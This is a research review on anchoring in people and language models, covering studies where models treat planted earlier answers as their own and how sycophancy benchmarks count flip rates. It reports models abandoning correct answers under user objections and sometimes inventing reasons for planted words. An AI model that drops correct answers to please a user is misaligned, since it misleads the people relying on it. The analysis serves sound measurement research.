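Anchoring isn't always a mistake. Lieder and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is more or less than 500 has probably chosen 500 for a reason, so a listener who knows little about the subject can sensibly treat it as a clue. This defence covers many experiments in which participants aren't told where the number came from, but not those in which it comes from a wheel of fortune.

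### Adjusting from a number of one's own

People also start from numbers they come up with themselves. Someone who has to guess the freezing point of vodka may remember that water freezes at 0°C and work downwards from there. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) argued that people adjust from these self-generated anchors but not from anchors an experimenter supplies.

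They explained the effect of supplied anchors differently, by *selective accessibility*. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 1,200 miles, people consider whether it might be about 1,200 miles long. This brings to mind facts that fit that length, which then influence their estimate.

A self-generated anchor differs somewhat from a self-generated prior, which is the subject's best estimate before seeing the evidence. People who estimate the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water already know that their starting number is wrong.

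In Epley and Gilovich's first experiment, when participants explained how they reached their answers, they described adjusting from an anchor only if they had generated it themselves. In two other experiments, participants nodded or shook their heads as they answered. The theory was that nodding makes people more willing to accept the value they have in mind. Those who nodded gave answers closer to the anchor, but only when they had generated the anchor themselves.

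Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, added that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value. A range of temperatures may seem plausible for the freezing point of vodka, so someone who adjusts down from 0°C will stop at the warm end of that range. People who try harder should adjust further. Epley and Gilovich had reported in 2005 that paying people for accuracy and warning them about anchoring each increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones.

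### Knowing which way to adjust

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed the simpler explanation that people differ in whether they know which way to adjust. People who start from the freezing point of water are usually sure that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, but those comparing an unfamiliar quantity with a supplied number often don't know whether to go up or down.

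They illustrate this with the number of hairs on a buffalo. After considering an anchor of 500,000, a person might guess 520,000. If the experimenter then offers money for accuracy, the person may worry about having gone too far, or in the wrong direction, and move back towards 500,000. Extra effort would then not increase the distance from the anchor, even though the person was adjusting all along.

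To test this, the researchers asked students to estimate the population of Colorado after considering an anchor of 10 million. They told some students whether the true figure was higher or lower than that. Afterwards, 48% of those students thought they hadn't moved far enough from the anchor, compared with 31% of the others.

In another experiment, 249 students answered ten questions with supplied anchors, and some could win $100 for accuracy. Among students who were told whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, the prize reduced anchoring on all ten questions. Among the others, it had no significant effect. The average anchoring index, calculated here from means, was 0.32 for students who were told the direction and 0.51 for those who were not. Telling people that a river is longer than 1,200 miles gives them evidence and rules out lower guesses, so some of this difference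 is not due to effort.

Simmons and colleagues also varied how sure people were of which way to adjust from an anchor, without telling them the direction. They asked when the television comedy *Seinfeld* first aired, with an anchor of either 1995, which was plausible, or 2005, which was obviously too late. For self-generated anchors, they asked some people for the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human and others for the average body temperature of a bobcat. Most people started from normal human temperature for both questions, but only the first makes it obvious which way to adjust. After giving a first answer, participants learned that they could win a prize for accuracy and had a chance to revise their answer.

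| Anchor | Direction | Example | Average revision, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Clear | *Seinfeld*, 2005 | 0.26 away from the anchor |
| Supplied | Unclear | *Seinfeld*, 1995 | 0.07 towards the anchor |
| Self-generated | Clear | Highest human temperature | 0.24 away from the anchor |
| Self-generated | Unclear | Bobcat temperature | 0.21 towards the anchor |

The direction of the revision depended on whether people knew which way to go rather than on who had produced the anchor. This is strong evidence against Epley and Gilovich's interpretation, but the evidence on self-generated anchors comes from a single pair of questions. Everyone who revised could also win a prize, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prize from that of the chance to revise. For supplied anchors, a small experiment with 57 students avoided this problem by offering money to only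 some of them from the start, and found a similar pattern.

Noise may also explain part of the bobcat result. First guesses about bobcats can fall on either side of the anchor, human temperature. If people's second guesses were less scattered, their average distance from the anchor would shrink, even if nobody believed they had adjusted too far. But this can't explain why the guesses about the highest human temperature moved further from the anchor.

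### Warnings and time limits

The evidence from warnings has not replicated well. Epley and Gilovich's original experiment had 48 participants. Smith and Norris, in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated it with three groups of about 200, using the same questions. The warning slightly increased adjustment from self-generated anchors in one group, made no difference in another and decreased it in the third. Across all three, it had no significant effect.

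FORRT's entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* in an online atlas of replications lists two further attempts to repeat experiments from the 2006 paper. One, on warnings, failed. The other had mixed results. Anchoring was robust, but its strength did not change with warnings, mental distraction, or how much participants liked thinking.

If people adjust from an anchor in steps and stop too soon, those with less time should take fewer steps and stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered experiments with 898 participants in total.

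In one experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing an anchor of about half or twice the true length. Some had only two minutes for 30 rivers. The high anchors raised the average estimate by 1,629 km under time pressure and by 1,507 km without it, but the difference was not significant. In another experiment, 368 people answered classic anchoring questions, either without a time limit or within seven seconds. Anchoring was strong again, and the time limit made no significant difference.

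Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Two of the experiments were poor tests of whether time pressure strengthens anchoring, because they didn't produce ordinary anchoring. In one, participants marked distances between cities on a visual scale, and a higher anchor led to lower estimates. In the other, participants chose between two possible counts of a letter on a screen, and the anchor had no significant effect.

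Röseler and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust steadily in one direction. They infer this from the final answers, without having observed the steps. People under time pressure might also have adjusted faster instead of stopping earlier. Still, the river experiment does not fit easily with a simple account of adjustment, because participants were told whether the true length was above or below the anchor, yet having more time did not lead them to adjust further.

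Röseler and colleagues suggest an alternative, similar to that of Simmons and colleagues, in which people may move away from an anchor and then partly back again. This fits the results better but is harder to disprove, because extra time or effort could then move an answer either way.

### What remains of the distinction

The idea that people process self-generated and supplied anchors differently now has little support. Röseler and colleagues write that researchers have dropped it, and that other experiments have falsified selective accessibility, the explanation Epley and Gilovich adopted for supplied anchors. But all four of Röseler and colleagues' own experiments used supplied anchors, so they provide no direct evidence about self-generated ones.

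In practice, people are still more certain which way to adjust from self-generated anchors than from supplied ones. Simmons and colleagues asked 105 people about the questions that Epley and Gilovich had used, and their average certainty on a seven-point scale was 5.6 for self-generated anchors and 4.6 for supplied ones. Part of this gap may come from who was counted. Studies of self-generated anchors normally exclude people who don't know the anchor, such as the year of the Declaration of Independence, and this removed about 20% of the self-generated answers here. The people who remained probably knew more about the subject.

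The effect of a self-generated anchor is also harder to measure. With supplied anchors, an experimenter can show 10 to one group and 65 to another and calculate an index. But everyone who thinks of the freezing point of water starts from the same number, so the experimenter can measure only how far they move from it. A small move might mean that the anchor influenced their answer, or just that they believed vodka's freezing point is close to water's.

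### Anchors in updating experiments

An assigned prior can affect the final answer both as information and as an anchor. Suppose doctors' w is 0.5 when they hear that a colleague puts a patient's risk at 90%, and 0.36 when they know the same number came from a wheel of fortune. Only the difference of 0.14 would then reflect trust in the colleague. An experimenter who tested only the colleague's estimate would greatly overstate how far the doctors had adopted it.

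Recording a subject's own prior avoids this problem only if the question doesn't mention a number. Take a doctor who privately believes that a risk is 40%, and suppose the index is again 0.36. If the researcher first asks whether the risk is above or below 10%, the doctor will report a prior of about 29%. If the question mentions 90% instead, the doctor will report 58%. Suppose the researcher provides no evidence and later asks again without mentioning a number. If the anchor has lost its effect by then, the doctor will answer 40%, and the researcher will record an update of +11 or −18 points.

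The anchor might instead shift the second answer as much as the first. Without evidence, the update would then correctly be zero, but both reported beliefs would be wrong. A researcher who compared posteriors across versions of the prior question would find a difference of up to 29 points and might attribute it to the evidence.

Asking people to recall their prior doesn't necessarily avoid anchoring. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors also influence people's judgments of recent behaviour. A question such as "Were you more or less than 50% sure before you read the article?" might therefore distort the remembered prior.

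The subject's own stated prior could act as an anchor too, though Howe and colleagues' experiment with coloured chips showed little sign of this.

If people treat their priors like the anchors in Simmons and colleagues' experiments, paying them for accuracy could also change the measured update. A doctor who sees a positive test knows which way to adjust, so payment might lead to a larger update. After mixed results, the direction is less clear, and the same payment might have no effect or even reduce the update. This is only a conjecture, because nobody in these anchoring experiments received evidence between two reports of a belief.

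### Anchoring in language models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, gave language models 60 questions in the usual two steps. For example, a model might decide whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimate the number. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, helped write the questions, and people selected them and checked the true answers. The researchers asked most models each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. For a large Qwen3 model, their budget allowed only 30 samples per question.

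The average index for the eleven models ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Huang and colleagues put the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6. Five models fell below that range, including the three most capable.

These averages are hard to compare with human results because Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of the index. If one question had an index of +0.3 (answers moved towards the anchors) and another had an index of −0.3 (answers moved away), the average would be 0.3 instead of zero. Huang and colleagues also counted any index above 1 as 1, which lowers the average.

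Another 40 questions began with an irrelevant statement. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" came before a question about the weight of a pelican. These statements substantially changed the answers to 5% of the questions for the large Qwen3 model, which was the least affected, and 67.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, which was the most affected. But the measure counted changes in either direction, so some answers may have moved away from the irrelevant number.

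Valencia-Clavijo used token probabilities to avoid random variation between answers. For each of six small, older models, the study calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and took the weighted average. The questions again concerned groups of countries in the United Nations, with anchors of 10 and 65. The typical shift was 7.2 points, an index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original human experiment.

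This doesn't mean that the models were less suggestible than people. A weak model may spread its probability over many answers, and the average of that spread stays near the middle of the scale whatever the anchor is. The human result also comes from the medians for a single question.

#### Whether longer reasoning helps

In Huang and colleagues' results, the two models that reasoned at length before answering had the lowest indices, 0.28 and 0.32. GPT-4o, which did not, had a slightly higher index of 0.34. These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the lower indices.

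In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made a closer comparison by changing how much the same model could reason. Seven models made business decisions on a scale of 7 or 11 options, with and without an irrelevant anchor in the description. The anchor moved their choices towards it by an average of 16% of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on the 11-option version, and each model's average was between 11% and 20%. These figures are not anchoring indices, because Kraishan didn't divide the shift by the distance between two anchors.

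More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiment, but the amount of reasoning varied less than intended. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only about 620 at that limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 whether the limit was high or low. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit and averaged more than a thousand tokens at every setting. The experiment also included only five anchoring questions. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a few hundred extra tokens remove anchoring, but they provide little evidence about much longer reasoning or the stronger models of late 2026.

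Instructing the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but the average reduction was only about a tenth of the original effect and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where its answers were anchored. This need not conflict with the first result, because the anchoring may have caused the mentions rather than the reverse.

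Huang and colleagues tried several other remedies on two smaller models. Telling the models to think carefully barely changed the index, which fell from 0.39 to 0.37 in one and rose from 0.46 to 0.47 in the other. Telling them to set out a standard for judging the answer before giving it lowered the index to 0.31 and 0.34, but it also increased the share of questions on which an irrelevant number affected the answers, from 29% to 33% in one model and from 35% to 50% in the other.

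#### Anchors that a model produces

All three studies used anchors that the researcher supplied, so none of them tests Epley and Gilovich's distinction in a language model. In the two-step task, the model does produce an answer of "higher" or "lower", which stays visible when it makes its estimate. Huang and colleagues traced how different words in the conversation affected Llama-3.1-8B's estimates on six questions, and found that this answer had barely any effect. But the answer gives only a direction, and a number that the model produced itself might have a stronger effect.

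Self-generated anchors would be easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can edit a number that a model has written down but not one in a person's head. For example, a model asked for the freezing point of vodka may first write down the freezing point of water. The researcher could raise that number in some runs and lower it in others, then calculate an anchoring index. The result would still depend on whether the model treated the altered text as its own.

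## Whether a language model treats an earlier answer as its own

Researchers who edit a model's earlier answer usually want to learn how the model revises answers it actually gave, but the edited answer is a fair substitute only if the model treats it as its own. Two studies tested whether authorship matters by attributing a model's real first answer to someone else. In one, the model no longer stuck to the answer. In the other, it resisted bad advice about equally well whether the answer was attributed to itself or to someone else.

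### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues questioned each model in two turns. In the first, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. In the second, it learned what another language model had supposedly answered and how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100%, and then gave a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also chose whether to show the model its first answer or replace it with "xx".

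Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Most of the changes came after the adviser disagreed:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
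| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% follows from the other figures because the average weights the three kinds of advice equally. The overall gap of 19 points therefore depends on the mix of advice, and would have been 46 points with only disagreeing advisers.

Seeing the answer also affected the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. With no advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer rose by 21 points on average if the answer was visible and stayed the same if it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, a term from research on how people grow fonder of an option after choosing it. Asking the model to state its confidence might have given a different result. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence reflects a model's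 commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, it often changed that answer on weak advice. A Bayesian would switch only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence, so an adviser who was right 50% of the time should never change a confident answer. With that adviser, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

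### The no-advice baseline

The condition with a hidden answer and no advice shows how often answers change for no good reason. The model gets no new information and cannot see its earlier answer, so any changes must come from randomness in its output or from the different wording of the second question. GPT-4o, which answered a harder version of the task, changed 35.2% of its answers in this condition.

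GPT-4o changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones after opposing advice, so seeing the answer seems to have made it slightly less likely to change. But without advice, it changed almost no visible answers (0.7%). Opposing advice therefore raised the rate of change by 53 points when the answer was hidden and by 83 points when it was visible. Most of GPT-4o's apparent tendency to keep a visible answer came from a drop in random changes. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model was so sensitive to opposing advice that the rates were close to their ceiling.

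The baseline also affects Kumaran and colleagues' second main finding, that models give too much weight to opposing advice but not to supporting advice. They compared each model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence Bayes' rule would give. The last two columns subtract the result without advice, which they didn't do when they measured overweighting with hidden answers. All figures are in percentage points.

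| Model, first answer hidden | No advice | Opposing advice | Supporting advice | Opposing, minus baseline | Supporting, minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.1 | −30.0 | +5.1 | −30.1 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.9 | −33.8 | +2.7 | −25.9 | +10.6 |
| GPT-4o | −15.4 | −31.2 | −1.5 | −15.8 | +13.9 |

GPT-4o lost 15 points of confidence in its first answer before anyone disagreed with it. Regression to the mean could cause this loss, because a model tends to choose whichever option happens to look better in the first call. Inviting the model to change its answer might also have lowered its confidence. After subtracting this baseline loss, GPT-4o overreacted to supporting advice almost as much as to opposing advice. The subtraction is rough, since confidence near the top of the scale has little room to rise. It makes little difference for Gemma 3 12B, where the asymmetry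 between the two kinds of advice remains large.

Kumaran and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The abstract still includes both conclusions, that models stick to answers they can see and that they give too much weight to contradiction.

### Crediting the answer to another model

Kumaran and colleagues considered three simpler explanations for why Gemma stuck to visible answers. One was that it copied the answer without rereading the question. To test this, they asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, which it could always answer correctly, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own right ones, so it was not just copying.

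Text in the conversation might also outweigh facts that the model has to recall from training. The researchers therefore invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it could see that answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

Finally, the researchers told Gemma that its first answer had come from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the bias arises from a drive for self-consistency and applies only to the model's own answers.

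However, besides attributing the answer to another model, the new instructions said that model's accuracy was unknown and invited Gemma to change that model's answer instead of its own. The accuracy warning might be why the answer didn't influence Gemma. The main experiment gives some reason to suspect this, because changes fell from about 12% to almost none when an adviser with a stated accuracy agreed with Gemma's hidden answer. Another model's support could evidently make Gemma keep an answer, at least when that model's accuracy was stated.

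### Replaying a whole argument

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B difficult four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. Ni then presented the question again, followed by a note in which "another participant" named an answer. In some versions, the model's earlier reasoning and answer appeared before the note, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's worked solution. The wording was the same in both cases.

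The results below are for 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The first two columns of figures show how often it abandoned a correct first answer after a note naming a wrong option. The last two show how often it corrected a wrong first answer after a note naming the right one.

| Text before the note | Correct answers lost, bare note | Correct answers lost, note with false argument | Wrong answers corrected, bare note | Wrong answers corrected, note with true argument |
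|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| Full solution, as its own | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |
| Full solution, as another's | 1.0% | 16.1% | 44.8% | 80.0% |
| Answer only, as its own | 8.4% | 30.9% | 43.9% | 89.7% |
| Answer only, as another's | 10.5% | 40.3% | not reported | not reported |

A full solution protected correct answers whether or not the model appeared to have written it. Ni measured how often answers changed with no note and subtracted those rates. The solution then reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 22.3 points when the solution appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 when it appeared as somebody else's. It reduced the effect of a false argument by 16.3 and 15.8 points, respectively. The protection could still differ by a few points depending on who appeared to have written the solution.

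The same solutions made wrong answers harder to correct, and here authorship may have mattered. A bare correct note fixed 23.3% of wrong answers when the faulty reasoning appeared as the model's own, and 44.8% when it appeared as another participant's. Part of this gap existed without any note: the model corrected 8.5% of the errors in its own turn and 15.7% of those credited to someone else. After subtracting these rates, the solution reduced corrections by 40 points when it was the model's own (95% interval about 15 to 64) and by 32 points when it was not (about 10 to 53). Ni's data show that authorship made little difference to resisting bad advice, but these estimates are too imprecise to settle whether it affects how readily a model accepts good advice.

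In Ni's baseline, the model received the original question again, with no note and no earlier solution. Ni had set the model to choose the most probable token every time, but small differences in computation still changed 5.2% of the correct answers and 21.4% of the wrong ones. With the correct note, the model fixed 80.2% of errors, and without this baseline a reader might credit the note with all of those fixes.

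### Why the two studies might disagree

The most interesting difference is that Gemma saw only a single letter, while Qwen usually saw an argument. A reader can check an argument regardless of who wrote it, but the value of a letter alone depends on how reliable its author is. If this explains the disagreement, authorship should matter more in Ni's experiment when the model sees only an answer.

Ni's results lean in this direction. Once the rates without a note were subtracted, an answer alone reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 17.5 points if it was the model's own and by 9.4 if it was another participant's. The effect of a false argument fell by 7.5 points with the model's own answer and rose by 2.5 with another participant's. But about a fifth of the responses with another participant's answer reached the length limit before finishing, and Ni draws no conclusion from that condition.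 Counting the unfinished responses differently could reverse the result.

The instructions are another possible cause. Kumaran and colleagues may have exaggerated the effect of authorship by warning Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Ni may have reduced it, because every version with an earlier solution ended with a question about whether the model wanted to keep or change "your answer", even when the only answer shown was another participant's. The model might have treated that answer as its own. Ni mentions this flaw but doesn't know which way it biased the results.

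The studies also used different tasks and models, and each tested the effect of changing the answer's author in only one model. Kumaran and colleagues found the difference between visible and hidden answers in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview as well, so that finding is more general than their claim about its cause. For example, o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 42.6% of the time when it was hidden. Repeating the comparison of authors in one model, with the same instructions and with answers given both as bare letters and as full arguments, would settle much of the disagreement.

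### Whether models notice planted text

In both studies, the model generated the answer that the researchers attributed to someone else. Researchers who plant an answer, however, usually write it themselves and present it as the model's. The model might then detect that it would not have given that answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models treat an earlier answer as their own. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model typically answered that it was an accident.

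The model could have worked this out just by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether it also used some record of what it had been about to say, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" and added it while the model processed the original sentence. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" pattern only after the planted word did not have a similar effect. The results were strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

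A model can therefore sometimes detect planted text, but a random word is an easy case because a plausible wrong option would fit the model's expectations much better. If detection depends on how unlikely the planted text is, the same experiment could test how a model revises its own estimate at some values and how it responds to someone else's at others. For example, a model that would have put a patient's risk at 40% might accept a planted 30% as its own earlier estimate but treat a planted 90% as somebody else's mistake. Lindsey also measured only whether models disowned the word. A number could still influence an answer after the model had rejected it, as with the wheel of fortune.

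#### Reasoning the model wrote itself

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, planted a wrong answer at the end of otherwise correct reasoning about school mathematics problems. Qwen 2.5-3B, a very small model, gave the wrong answer in 63% of cases when the reasoning had been prepared in advance and in 69% when the model had written the reasoning itself. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.24), and the second rate would be expected to be lower, not higher, if the model were better at detecting a planted line among its own words.

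In both versions, though, the model hadn't written the final line. The comparison shows that it made little difference who wrote the surrounding reasoning, but it can't show how the model would treat its own wrong conclusion. The result may also be specific to small models. With prepared reasoning, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the planted answer every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. A large model may detect that the last line contradicts the calculation.

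The position of the planted answer also mattered. In a test on Qwen 2.5-7B, Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line of the reasoning to a heading above the question, and the rate at which the model followed it fell from 59% to 2%. Ni found that a wrong note with no argument caused more errors just before the model answered than before the question, while a note with a false argument caused more errors before the question. A researcher who compares a model's own answer in one place with a planted answer in another may therefore be measuring the effect of position.

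### A belief the model could not see

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for scientific findings that surprise a language model. The system measures surprise by asking the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, showing it some evidence, and asking again. A February 2026 update reports a test of whether GPT-4o combines its prior with the evidence.

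Agarwal and colleagues used the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, to which GPT-4o initially gave a probability of 0.96. They then gave the model 25 statements in favour and 25 against. Its new answers gave a probability of 0.51, and they conclude that it had completely ignored its prior. Their own system, which uses a formula to combine the answers from before and after the evidence, produced 0.74.

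The formula counts the two sets of answers equally, so its result is close to the average of 0.96 and 0.51, not an independent standard for how far the model should have moved. A Bayesian would stay at 0.96 if the statements on each side were equally strong, because they would cancel out. But if the statements were a fair sample of all the evidence, an even split would itself be surprising for a strong predictor, and the probability should fall. GPT-4o may also have treated the second question as being about whether these 50 statements supported the hypothesis, which would make 0.51 a sensible answer.

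The test used only one hypothesis, but it shows why a prior's visibility matters. Agarwal and colleagues don't describe showing the model its earlier answers alongside the evidence. If it couldn't see them, it had to form its prior again from what it knew, as Gemma did when its answer was hidden. Its weak adherence to that prior would then be little evidence of how it would treat an estimate it could see. By contrast, the clinical model that gave supplied risk estimates a weight of about 0.3 could see those estimates.

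### What a planted answer can stand in for

Counts of changed answers are misleading because a model's own answer normally agrees with what the model believes, but a planted one often doesn't. The counts can exaggerate how differently the model treats the two kinds of answer. In the task with even numbers, Gemma changed 74.5% of planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own right ones. Its final answers were correct 74.5% of the time in the first case and 91.2% in the second. Replacing its answer with a wrong one therefore raised the rate of changed answers by about 66 points but lowered accuracy by about 17.

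Ni's experiment has a similar contrast. Ni planted a solution for a wrong option on questions the model had first answered correctly. With no further advice, only 18.0% of the final answers were wrong, so the model rejected the planted solution at least 82% of the time. When shown its own wrong solutions, it corrected just 8.5% of them. This gap doesn't show that the model kept those solutions because they were its own, since they came from questions it was more likely to get wrong. Attributing the same wrong solutions to another participant kept the questions the same and raised the correction rate only to 15.7%.

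A study that plants an answer can therefore measure how much that text, in that position, changes what the model says next, provided that the study also measures what the model says without the text. Whether the result carries over to the model's own answers depends on what the researcher planted. Ni's results suggest that it does when the planted text is a full argument the model might plausibly have written, at least for resisting bad advice. When the planted text is a bare letter or number, Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model may hold on to its own answer more firmly than to the same answer from somebody else. If the model would hardly ever give the planted answer, a change may only mean that the model has returned to the belief it held all along.

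## What sycophancy tests count as giving in

Most tests of sycophancy start from an answer the model itself gave. The model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the model answers again. Researchers report a *flip rate*, the share of answers that changed. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial models this way on questions about mathematics and medicine. They called a change from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right "progressive."

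In the stricter sense, sycophancy means moving towards a user's view by more than the user's statement justifies. A model may also change its answer because the objection helped it find a real mistake, or because its answers vary even without an objection. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) criticises SycEval for mixing justified changes with capitulation. Its own test has separate rules for resisting pressure and for changing position when the user supplies new evidence.

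### Flips without any pressure

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The model answers half of them correctly 95% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. A researcher asks every question twice, in separate conversations, and never challenges an answer.

| Questions | Right at first | Then wrong | Wrong at first | Then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 475 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 500 hard | 300 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
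| All 1,000 | 775 | 144 (18.5%) | 225 | 144 (64%) |

The model dropped 18.6% of its right answers and 64% of its wrong ones between the two rounds, even though no user objected. The rates differ only because it started with 775 right answers and 225 wrong ones. In each direction, 144 answers changed, so the model was right 77.5% of the time in both rounds. If a user had objected in between, the researcher might have concluded that the model yields much more readily to valid corrections than to mistaken ones.

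If p is the chance of a right answer to a given question, the two rates are:

right to wrong = average of p(1 − p) / average of p

wrong to right = average of p(1 − p) / (1 − average of p)

The second rate is higher whenever the model is right more than half the time. This is regression to the mean, with the first answer as the noisy measurement. Every wrong first answer in the example came from a question the model usually gets right.

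The same noise can look like good judgement. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures whether models accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. If such a test sorted questions by a single first answer, the model above would seem to discriminate between correct and incorrect suggestions by 45 points, even if it had received none.

#### When the first answer stays visible

The calculation assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. But in most sycophancy tests the model can see its first answer, and Kumaran and colleagues found that unprompted changes are much rarer when that answer is visible than when it is hidden.

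An objection can undo this protection, however, because it may lead the model to work the question out again, and the model then tends to return to its usual answer whatever the user said. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found evidence of this using 240 short moral stories. They compared each conversation with a copy that left out the user's objection. When the model had really given an earlier answer that went against its usual verdict, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate of switching back by 33 to 77 points in nine of ten models, and the wording of the objection made little difference. Huang and Zhang conclude that flips from such unusual answers mostly measure a return to the model's typical behaviour.

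Models are also more likely to actually give in to an objection when the question is uncertain. After subtracting the changes that occurred without an objection, Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts were divided than on stories where they all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 25.5 points over all the stories and 91.7 points on the ten where it was least decided. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how many borderline questions the test contains.

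#### Keeping only what the model knows

Many researchers discard questions that the model gets wrong at first. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy with 1.2 million trials, kept a multi-turn trial only if the model's first answer was correct. A correct first answer doesn't ensure that the model knew the answer. In the example above, 300 of the 775 right answers came from questions that the model gets wrong 40% of the time. The medical study looked for shifts towards the user's particular false claim, which should exclude some but not all random changes.

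A stricter screen helps less than one might expect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the researchers swapped the options. If the swap amounted to a second independent try, this screen would lower the rate of unprompted flips in the example from 18.5% to 15%. Requiring five correct answers in a row would lower it to 8%. The researchers also counted a question as flipped if at least one of the wrong opinions changed the answer, which makes random flips more likely to be counted. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a random flip, the chance of at least one in three attempts is 14%.

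### What SycEval's percentages are shares of

Fanous and colleagues reported sycophancy in 58.2% of cases. Of 15,345 graded responses to objections, 6,679 (43.5%) were progressive and 2,250 (14.7%) were regressive. The 43.5% and 14.7% are not comparable with the 64% and 18.5% in the example, because they are shares of all responses rather than of the answers that were initially wrong or right.

With this shared denominator, independent re-asking would produce equal percentages, 14.4% each way in the example. Random flips alone therefore can't explain why progressive changes were three times as common as regressive ones, as long as right and wrong answers were equally likely to receive objections. Random flips could still have inflated both figures. If objections never prevented a random flip, these flips could account for at most 14.7 points of each figure, or about half of the 58.2% total.

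The percentages also don't show whether the models gave in more readily when the user was right, because that depends on what share of the answers were wrong to begin with. If half of the objections were to wrong answers, the models corrected 87% of their wrong answers and abandoned 29% of their right ones. If three-quarters were, the models gave in about 58% of the time whether or not the user was right.

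Noise also matters for later uses of the benchmark. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied it to three small open models at several stages of training to find out when sycophancy develops. The regressive rate was highest in the base models (59% to 78%), which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. In the finished models it was 43% to 68%.

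Base models may well be less consistent, so more of their flips could be random. If a base model changed 66% of its right answers after an objection and 50% without one, the objection would account for 16 points. A finished model with rates of 43% and 10% would flip less often, but the objection would account for 33 points. The 50% and 10% control rates are invented, but they show that the flip rate can fall while sycophancy grows. Yang and colleagues found that the base models were the least sycophantic on a different test, which measured emotional validation and similar behaviour without asking for a second answer.

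### Telling the model which answer to give

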